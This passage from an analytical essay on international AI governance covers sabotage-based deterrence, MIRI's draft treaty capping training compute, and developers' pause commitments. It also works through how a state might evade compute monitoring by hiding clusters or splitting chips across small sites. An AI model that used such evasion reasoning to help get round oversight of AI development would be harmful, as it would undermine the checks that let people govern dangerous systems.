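Suppose that C is 2.5, as in the example, and that a country caught cheating ends up with nothing. The required chance of detection is then 75% if undetected cheating is worth 10, and 97.5% if it is worth 100. People who believe that superintelligence brings total dominance must therefore want almost certain detection, unless a country that is caught would suffer much more.

### Delay as a deterrent

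MIRI also argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Physical attacks would probably miss some of the hardware. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In simulated crises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, and both continued building AI, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

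Root (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In the model's simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough. Adding repeated rounds, new weapons and the possibility of a first strike to Root's model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

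Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, raised a different problem in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a country loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival wreck it. If so, by the earlier formula for a target's choice, a threat of sabotage cannot work even when the target is certain that the sender will act.

A country that holds back does at least save the money it would have spent. Let M be what it still has to spend, V the value of success, and s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. If the project would otherwise succeed, holding back is better when

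M > (1 − s) × V

Suppose a project would cost $500bn and be worth $2tn if it succeeded. To deter a country from starting it, sabotage must have more than a 75% chance of stopping it. Once the country has spent $400bn, quitting would save only $100bn, so the chance must exceed 95%. The threat is therefore much stronger before a project starts, which fits Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence. If success is worth $10tn, the chance must exceed 95% even before the project starts.

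A sender could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening to damage more than the project. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working in the $2tn example, and a successful attack would also do more than $1tn of other damage, the target is better off not starting. But that damage would have to fall on power stations, ports or other targets outside AI. MIRI warns that this kind of punishment is much more likely to lead to war.

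Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage would slow the rival down, and so would the need to protect itself. If the state making the threats reserved its harshest ones for the most dangerous methods, the rival might choose safer methods. They hope to postpone superintelligence for some years, until countries have a more reliable way to check on each other.

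Critics may underrate how much a delay matters in a race to be first. An American project that lost a year to sabotage might also lose its lead, since Chinese models are only months behind. The commenter who defended the paper counted stealing a model as sabotage because it also narrows the gap. But a delay protects nobody against loss of control unless people use the time to make AI safer, and theft puts a dangerous model in more hands. The target might also carry on in secret, as Iraq did after the attack on its reactor. Sabotage therefore can't be relied on to prevent superintelligence, but it might still make a race slower and less attractive.

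### Retaliation by a nuclear power

The threat is also hard to believe because the target could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on an American data centre would probably be even more dangerous for China. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

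The two authors suggest that the United States might promise massive retaliation in advance, which could strengthen that fear. But if China had also publicly promised to attack any American recursion, neither country could easily back down. Fearon saw this danger in tying one's hands through public commitments.

Mazarr thinks that neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. An attacker may not need to hit that many, since few of them can train the largest models. But developers could move the work to other sites, and Wildeford and Delaney expect training to depend less on particular buildings. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block an attack. A state threatening sabotage would therefore have to act early, when it had the least evidence of danger.

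Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that come from the race itself. A frightened government might indeed attack a rival's project even if nobody had written about MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after the strikes of June 2025. When they say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, they mean retaliation by the state making the threat, which doesn't show how that state could avoid retaliation by its target.

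Covert interference is less likely to start a war than an open attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology, and a standoff over AI could be stable if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. But the least risky measures are also the least likely to stop a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if covert and cyber methods fail, states are left with threats of missile attack, which would be unstable. A state that needs near-certain success therefore has to rely on the threats its rival has most reason to doubt. The risk of war remains an objection to open attacks, and it would be the most serious one for any leader who had to order them.

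### Whether the threat is legitimate

Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the danger, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

The self-defence argument is strongest when a project is about to give one state the power to destroy another. It is much weaker against a company that says it wants to cure diseases and whose progress outsiders cannot judge. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people regard training AI models as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. International law generally permits force in self-defence only against an armed attack or, on some readings, an imminent one, and training a model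 is neither.

Coercion can still be credible, as de Gaulle learned in 1945. But if others regard the state making the threat as the aggressor, it will find fewer allies and suffer more if it acts. Whether MAIM looks like aggression may depend on whether that state stops its own project. If the United States threatened to destroy Chinese data centres while it built superintelligence in Texas, China would have little reason to comply, because the United States would dominate it either way.

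### Who would pay for an attack

An attack on a data centre would hurt its owner first, but also any hospitals, banks and other businesses that used the same computers. Moving data centres away from cities would protect the neighbours but not these customers. An attack on the chip supply would hurt people in many more countries, and the attacker's own developers would probably need Taiwan's chips too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

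If the target retaliated in kind, it would probably attack the sender's data centres, so the sender's technology companies would have good reason to lobby against the initial attack. As with sanctions, the people whom that attack might save would probably have less influence, though the possible losses are far greater on both sides.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuading, since their job is already to spy on rivals and prepare attacks. This makes it easy to believe that states are preparing for sabotage. But preparing risks little compared with an attack, which a political leader would have to approve.

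Suppose a leader thinks that domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war. Let d be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination, e the chance that an attack prevents this, and x the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. Ignoring smaller costs, an attack makes sense only if

d × e > x

If d is 10% and e is 60%, the leader should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 6%. Waiting for better evidence may not help. If d later rises to 60% but e falls to 10% because the project is more advanced, the limit is still 6%. A leader who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone might accept a higher risk, but would have just as much reason to stop the projects at home.

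Governments have not talked about AI as if they expected to make this choice. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the American government called winning the race imperative in its 2025 action plan. Mazarr says that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. China's vague warning over the American order against DeepSeek in October 2026 was much weaker than a threat of sabotage. Officials may have secret plans for sabotage, but these cannot deter rivals who do not know about them.

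### Reassurance and earlier limits

Some researchers would rather give rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. It suggests that even a modest increase in their confidence might keep them from starting a preventive war. Such a promise is hard to make credible because, once superintelligence exists, the government that made it may be too powerful for anyone to punish for breaking it.

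Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both hide, disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI infrastructure more resilient over slowing American progress. This approach is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. It would lower the risk of an attack, but it would also make it harder to stop a project that was about to escape control.

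MIRI accepts deterrence but wants to apply it much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can see a factory or a data centre more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and a state that acted at that stage would have more time. But countries would also have to give up some useful AI that might never have become dangerous.

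## A draft treaty that would be enforced against countries outside it

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would put such controls on chips and data centres, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. The coalition would therefore also have to stop development in countries that never signed the treaty, by force if necessary.

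### Limits on training and chips

Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the treaty's limit. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of older models would be limited to 10^23 operations. People could keep using existing models, and small training runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

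Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break this rule by accident. Each member would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, at first in person. If they couldn't tell, they could have the chips switched off. If the coalition suspected a hidden site, the member would have to open it within 24 hours of being ordered to.

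An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. A technical body under it would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Members would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Countries outside the treaty would face a "presumption of denial" when they tried to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Washington already applies this standard to most Chinese buyers of advanced chips. Members would also need the coalition's approval to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, including the processors in phones and many other ordinary products. Restricting these sales could hurt outsiders far more than a ban on AI chips alone, but it would also cost exporters in member countries far more.

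Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking its limits in order to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Under the draft, a forbidden training run "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so members would not have to prove what the developer intended.

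A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote these terms with North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind.

### A country that refuses to join

Suppose Norland, an imaginary rich country without nuclear weapons, stays out of the treaty. It bought 20,000 H100-equivalents for roughly $600m before the treaty and now wants to train a powerful model with them. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, its training run would pass 10^24 operations in about 14 hours and 10^26 in about two months.

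Norland would keep its existing chips under a ban on new sales. MIRI argues in a post on countries outside the treaty that such stocks would shrink as chips wore out and became obsolete. But training also becomes more efficient. If Norland lost half its chips every three years while the computation needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, its remaining chips could still train more than twice as many such models each year as the year before. The ban would work better if research restrictions slowed these efficiency gains, or if it began before Norland had bought so many chips.

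The coalition would therefore have to find the cluster without Norland's help. Norland has not agreed to inspections, so the 24-hour rule does not apply to it, and its police will not search for chips on the coalition's behalf. Members would have to rely on satellites, spies, sales records and informants, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

### How small a data centre outsiders could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for AI agreements, including MIRI's draft. They sorted the proposed measures into those that prevent misuse of monitored chips, those that keep new chips under control, and those that find hidden chips. They then asked how small a facility could become before the measures stopped working.

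Inspectors can monitor even a small cluster of chips if they know where it is, and few factories make new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. From public evidence, they estimate that the smallest cluster a search could find is about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the facility.

The main clue is cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and might occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those on many commercial buildings. Smaller clusters are also harder to spot by their electricity use, since millions of businesses use as much power as 100 of these chips.

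Koopmanschap and Barten based the figure of 10,000 largely on one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all those below, but there were only four of them. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger one would be difficult. They also looked at sales records. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Norland's 20,000 chips would be 2% of that million.

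Norland's cluster is twice the size that satellites can reliably find, so the coalition will almost certainly notice if Norland builds it openly. Norland could instead spread the chips over 20 sites with 1,000 each and train one model across all of them. Developers do not yet train their largest models this way, but leading AI companies publish research on how to do it.

The treaty would cover clusters far smaller than a satellite can detect. With 100 H100s, a developer could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about four months. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, even for a member's own government. A model trained at that limit with 2025 methods would probably not be dangerous, so missing a few clusters would not matter much at first, but it would matter more as training became more efficient.

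In their own summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten say a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest computation a developer needs takes more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A commenter on the summary adds that letting people use existing models makes monitoring harder, because any activity would be suspicious if every data centre had to be idle.

### Why the limit would not last

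*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 H100-equivalents several months to train today. The table shows how many a developer would need later to train an equally capable model in the same time. The first column of results covers the case where restrictions on research slow progress to a factor of 1.5 a year.

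| Years from now | Factor of 1.5 a year | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 67,000 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 44,000 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1,200 | below 1 |
| 8 | 3,900 | 15 | below 1 |

The cluster would be too small to find reliably after just over two years at the slowest estimate Barnett cites, and after seven months at the fastest. The restrictions on research would extend this to between five and six years, if they worked that well. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, although they say doing so is normally a bad idea.

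Research is harder to police than chips. A few people with ordinary computers might discover a better training method, and one discovery can bring years' worth of progress. According to one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. Members could interview their own researchers and track where they worked, but some might move to Norland. MIRI would have members arrest people who do forbidden research, even abroad. The coalition could arrest those who had left only if they came home or passed through a country willing to hand them over.

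### Breakout time

Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to do so. The coalition needs this to be longer than the time required to notice the project, agree on a response and stop it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed the same idea, with limits meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

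Suppose the coalition would need five months to discover Norland's project, three to agree on what to do and four to stop it. If Norland could get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one in eight months, the coalition would be four months too late. It would therefore have to ban not only dangerous models but also any model from which a developer could build a dangerous one in a year or less.

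The case for a low limit is stronger for AI than for uranium enrichment, because existing models help researchers build better ones. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may therefore take much less time than the fifth before it, whereas having half the material for a bomb does not make the second half easier to produce. Forecasts of AI progress are also uncertain, so a coalition that needed one year might aim for two or three.

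The treaty could provide the extra time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. Scher and colleagues note that if members destroyed the existing chips and closed the chip factories, a country starting again might need a decade or more. They rejected this because people would lose the use of the AI they already have, and proposed optional caps on chip production instead.

A stricter limit may be impossible to apply to models that already exist. Anyone can keep a copy of a published model, so Norland could start from the best of those whatever the treaty allowed. Companies could promise to delete stronger models that they had kept private, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The largest published models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Countries that want a low limit therefore have reason to agree on it early,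 before models exceed it.

### From sanctions to force

Suppose the coalition finds Norland's cluster in time and demands that Norland shut it down. Sanctions would be unusually severe, because the United States and China would impose them together. Norland would have no economy of comparable size to trade with instead, and a government that cared about its electronics imports might give in before the sanctions began.

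If it did not, sanctions would probably be too slow. About half of the sanctions in the dataset described earlier lasted more than a year, while Norland needs two months for a run of 10^26 operations. The coalition would soon have to choose between sabotage, an attack and letting Norland finish.

Under the earlier formula for a target's choice, the success of a threat depends heavily on detection. Suppose Norland values the project at $50bn and would lose $100bn if the coalition carried out its threats. If Norland is sure that complying will keep it safe, the threat works when the chance that the coalition detects the project, multiplied by the chance that it then acts, is above one half. If Norland uses one large data centre and the chance of detection is 95%, the threat works even if the coalition is only slightly more likely than not to act. If Norland spreads its chips over small sites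 and lowers the chance of detection to 30%, it will go ahead even if it is certain that the coalition would act on detection.

The draft deals with assurance better than most of the threats in earlier cases. A member that attacks must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Norland could also join the treaty and regain access to chips under supervision. But the United States and China could each veto the coalition's decisions, so either could probably block a finding that Norland had complied. Norland's leaders might also remember that Gaddafi was overthrown and killed after Libya disarmed.

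The Executive Council is also supposed to review each attack and respond if it was unnecessary or excessive. Since the Council acts by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's agreement. This veto makes the threat of enforcement more credible because the two main enforcers can act more easily, but it gives other countries less protection against misuse of force.

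### Whether worried leaders would enforce

Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules against others. This is plausible in Norland's case, because a president who had given up much of the American AI industry to avoid extinction would be very unlikely to let a small country risk causing it with 20,000 chips.

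The argument assumes that leaders joined because they feared superintelligence wherever it was built, but a government could have other reasons. China might accept a pause to stop the United States from getting further ahead. An American president might want to protect jobs. Such leaders would have good reason to hold back their own developers or their main rival's, but much less reason to bomb a third country.

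A country that pauses its own AI development loses money, but one that attacks a nuclear power to enforce a pause also risks nuclear war. Suppose Norland were Russia, its project had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, and an attack had a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. By the formula in the previous section, which counts the disaster and a nuclear war as equally bad, attacking would make sense only if it had less than a 2.5% chance of causing such a war. So a leader could sincerely fear superintelligence and still decide not to attack.

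Even two determined governments might each wait for the other to act. Article XII allows members to attack but does not oblige them to. If either Washington or Beijing destroyed Norland's cluster, both would be safer, but the attacker would bear the burden and most of the blame. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand who would act, although each might be unwilling to give the other's armed forces that role.

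A worried leader might also respond by racing. MIRI concedes that if members still had their own chips and doubted they could stop an outside project, they might abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence first. The more they feared someone else would build it, the more tempting this would become. Barnett's claim therefore holds only for leaders who think superintelligence would be disastrous even if their own country built it.

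Fear may also fade. The treaty could last for decades, through many changes of government, and if it worked there would be no disaster to remind people why they had signed it. A new president might see only the profits his country was giving up, and Norland could reasonably wait for such a president.

### Countries that never agreed

States are generally bound only by treaties they have accepted, a rule set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Norland would therefore break no promise by training a large model. The countries that accepted inspections under the nuclear treaty, by contrast, had joined it.

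The coalition would not need Norland's consent to withhold chips. Countries can usually decide what to export. Trade agreements limit this, but governments often rely on the agreements' exceptions for national security. Sanctions are harder to justify the further they go, but states often impose them.

To justify force, Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require members to act first. The objection to MAIM applies here too, because a training run is not an armed attack. Members would promise each other not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise could not bind Norland or any ally that had also stayed outside the treaty.

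Threatening force to make Norland sign might not solve the problem either. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state accepted it because of a threat of force that violated the UN Charter. A later government in Norland could argue that the country's signature was never valid.

Defenders of the treaty can answer that Norland needs consent too. If superintelligence could kill everyone, Norland would be imposing that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. This is a strong moral argument if the danger is real and close. But governments disagree about how great the danger is, and the draft leaves that judgment to the coalition. In practice, this mostly means the two countries that have gained most from AI so far, and Norland might suspect them of protecting their lead.

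The Security Council offers a sounder legal basis because it can bind countries that have not consented. Agreement between the United States and China would remove two likely vetoes, though another permanent member could still block a resolution. The Council would probably not authorise force against a permanent member, but a resolution passed before anyone built a large cluster would make later enforcement against a country like Norland more legitimate and more credible.

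### Two alternatives

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, described earlier, would rely on withholding chips from countries that refuse safeguards. This threat is much more credible than a threat to attack, because suppliers don't have to decide whether a project is dangerous and run little risk of war by declining a sale. The country also knows it can end the penalty by accepting the safeguards.

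Denying chips to a determined country has the weakness of leaving it with the chips it already has. This might have stopped Norland if it had begun early enough, but it cannot stop Norland's present project. It would also put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips. MIRI's draft adds force for these cases, but force is also most dangerous in them if the country is China or the United States. Governments could agree to deny chips first and argue about force later. A country that expected force to follow might then stockpile chips while it still could.

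Both plans depend on the leading AI powers taking part. Some people instead propose that middle powers form a coalition and pressure any superpower that continued development. Middle powers have considerable leverage over chips through the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers described earlier, and through the German company that makes the optics for ASML's best machines. If these countries stopped supplying the United States, American companies could not replace the chips for years.

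American data centres already hold most of the world's AI chips. Cutting off the supply of chips would slow the next generation of projects without stopping the current one, and the US government would have time to retaliate. It could withhold the American parts used in ASML's machines, raise tariffs or threaten to withdraw military protection. Taiwan and South Korea depend on that protection, so their threats to stop supplying chips would be hard to believe. A cut-off would also provoke far more anger than the European fines on Google.

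A small coalition is easier to organise, since the Dutch government alone could stop the sale of ASML's best machines. But Washington would also know exactly whom to punish, so the other members would have to promise the Netherlands compensation and share the retaliation. The coalition would also have to make the same demand of China, because cutting off only the United States would help its main rival. No American president could agree to pause on those terms.

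Middle powers also could not credibly threaten to attack a superpower. Their best chance is probably to offer to keep supplying both superpowers if both accept limits. This could help leaders who already want a pause defend one at home. It is unlikely to force a pause on a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage, because such a government would care far more about finishing its project than about chips becoming scarcer or more expensive.

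### The danger of coercion without end

Matthew Barnett (who did not write *The Closing Window*) argued in 2023 that an indefinite global pause could itself be dangerous. As computers improved and training became cheaper, more people would be able to build forbidden systems. Enforcement that began with a few large data centres could expand to police inspections of home computers. Governments would have to watch and coerce more of the world, until enforcement required something close to a world government.

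The table above supports the first part of his argument. If the number of chips a project needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would fit within the treaty's limit of 16 in eight years. Peter Barnett agrees that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

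The draft treaty would restrict AI research and ban work on better AI chips so that governments would not need to keep widening their surveillance. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models, so controls on their research would affect far fewer people than controls on everyone's computer. If these measures failed, members would have to choose between much harsher enforcement and giving up, as Matthew Barnett feared.

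The second reply is that the pause is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have shown over several years that they can make AI systems do what people intend, and governments can control misuse. However, the draft has no end date. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either government could prolong the pause if it benefited from it. A rule that ended the restrictions unless both governments renewed them would reduce this danger, but either government could then end the pause by refusing to renew.

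Scher and colleagues also argue that racing ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a fair comparison if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. It is less persuasive to someone who expects slow progress and many competing developers, because the surveillance would start immediately while the concentration of power might never happen. That person could still support a shorter pause, or one that covered only very large clusters, since both would need much less coercion.

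### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are far from accepting such a treaty. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments agreed to a dialogue on AI that covers incidents and testing. Neither government has accepted a slowdown, and the dialogue does not commit them to act against a third country's project.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their draft soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the dialogue could serve that purpose. Peter Barnett suggests that the two countries tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Each could check the other's list against its own satellite images, which would help it notice undeclared sites and judge how far to trust the other's reports.

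Talks about incidents may also make leaders more worried about AI, and both MIRI's draft and Barnett's argument about enforcement depend on that worry. But exchanging information requires little sacrifice and is easy to stop, so it is weak evidence of what either government would do to a country like Norland. In the case of DeepSeek, Washington held back for fear of upsetting Beijing. Joint sanctions on a third country would avoid that problem and would be a much better test of whether the two governments could enforce anything together.

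## Promises by developers to pause or accept limits

Without a treaty like the one MIRI proposes, restraint depends largely on what developers promise. The American government could compel companies on its territory to accept limits, but it has mostly chosen not to. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that he had called off an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

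Anthropic's compliance with the order later that month restricting foreigners' access to its models shows that an American developer obeys when the US government insists. But the government has not publicly ordered any developer to stop training a model, so a developer's promise to stop has to be enforced in some other way.

### Why sincere promises get broken

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) how a government can make a promise honestly and later have good reason to break it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a government announces that it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, to discourage people from living there. If people build houses there anyway, the government will want to protect them. People who expect this will build, so the promise fails even though the government meant it.

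A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose a developer promises to stop if its models become dangerous. The promise requires nothing of it today and wins the trust of staff and customers. Three years later it has a dangerous model. Pausing would cost it $10bn, while breaking the promise would cost it $2bn in lost trust. The developer is better off breaking the promise, and anyone who foresees this will not rely on the promise. Its managers may have meant what they said when they made the promise, but may by then believe that a less careful rival would take the lead if they stopped.

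The developer can make its promise more credible by increasing what it would lose from a breach. Oliver Williamson compared this to giving hostages in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In the example, the developer could deposit money with a trustee and forfeit it if it broke the promise. If a breach were certain to be discovered, any deposit above $8bn would be enough. If the chance of discovery were only one half, the deposit would have to exceed $18bn, because the developer would expect to lose only half of the deposit and half of the trust. Williamson also warned that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. He thought a king should send someone he loves but the other side does not covet. Similarly, if a forfeited deposit went to a rival, the rival would have a reason to allege a breach.

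Another remedy is to give the people harmed by a breach the power to punish it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes an example. Seventeenth-century English kings were unreliable borrowers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the government's lenders had allies there, so a king who defaulted risked losing his revenue. Government debt rose from about £1m in 1688 to nearly £17m in 1697, though historians dispute how much of this was due to Parliament, since the country was also fighting an expensive war. AI developers have no similar arrangement, because the people whom a dangerous model would harm have no control over its developer's budget.

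A developer could also let an outsider decide whether it should pause, as many governments let independent central banks set interest rates. Or it could promise to pause only if its rivals do. It would then lose less by keeping its promise, but it would need to know whether its rivals had paused.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability at which the company would need stronger safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original text as saying this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

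Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update so far.

The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that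 more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

These reasons are plausible, but most of them would apply to any promise to stop alone in a competitive industry. Anthropic says that no careful developer had yet fallen behind by pausing. It therefore changed the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that a company free to revise its own rule would do this.

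The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Odysseus was tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The company's defenders answer that the policy always allowed revision and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

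The defenders are right about the text. But a company benefits when staff and outsiders think its promise is stronger than it is, and it loses some of their trust when they find out. People will also be less likely to believe the next developer that promises to pause.

Version 3.0 still contains some promises to delay, which depend on competitors and on whether a model is "highly capable". For now, a model meets that definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches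 them. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

These promises could have no effect in a close race. Suppose three equally advanced companies adopted them and none could yet show that its models were safe. None would have a lead or safer competitors to match, so all three could continue even if each would prefer that they all stop. To stop together, they would need an agreement, and each would need to be able to check what the others were doing internally.

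Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks its rivals already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trust cannot veto a weaker version.

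Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice a breach. Most can read the unredacted risk reports, and all can report violations anonymously. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

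The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is also supposed to examine the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the document's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

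The AI Responsibility Accord does not limit what a company may train. A developer could carry out every step and still build a system that its auditor considered dangerous. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the terms similarly.

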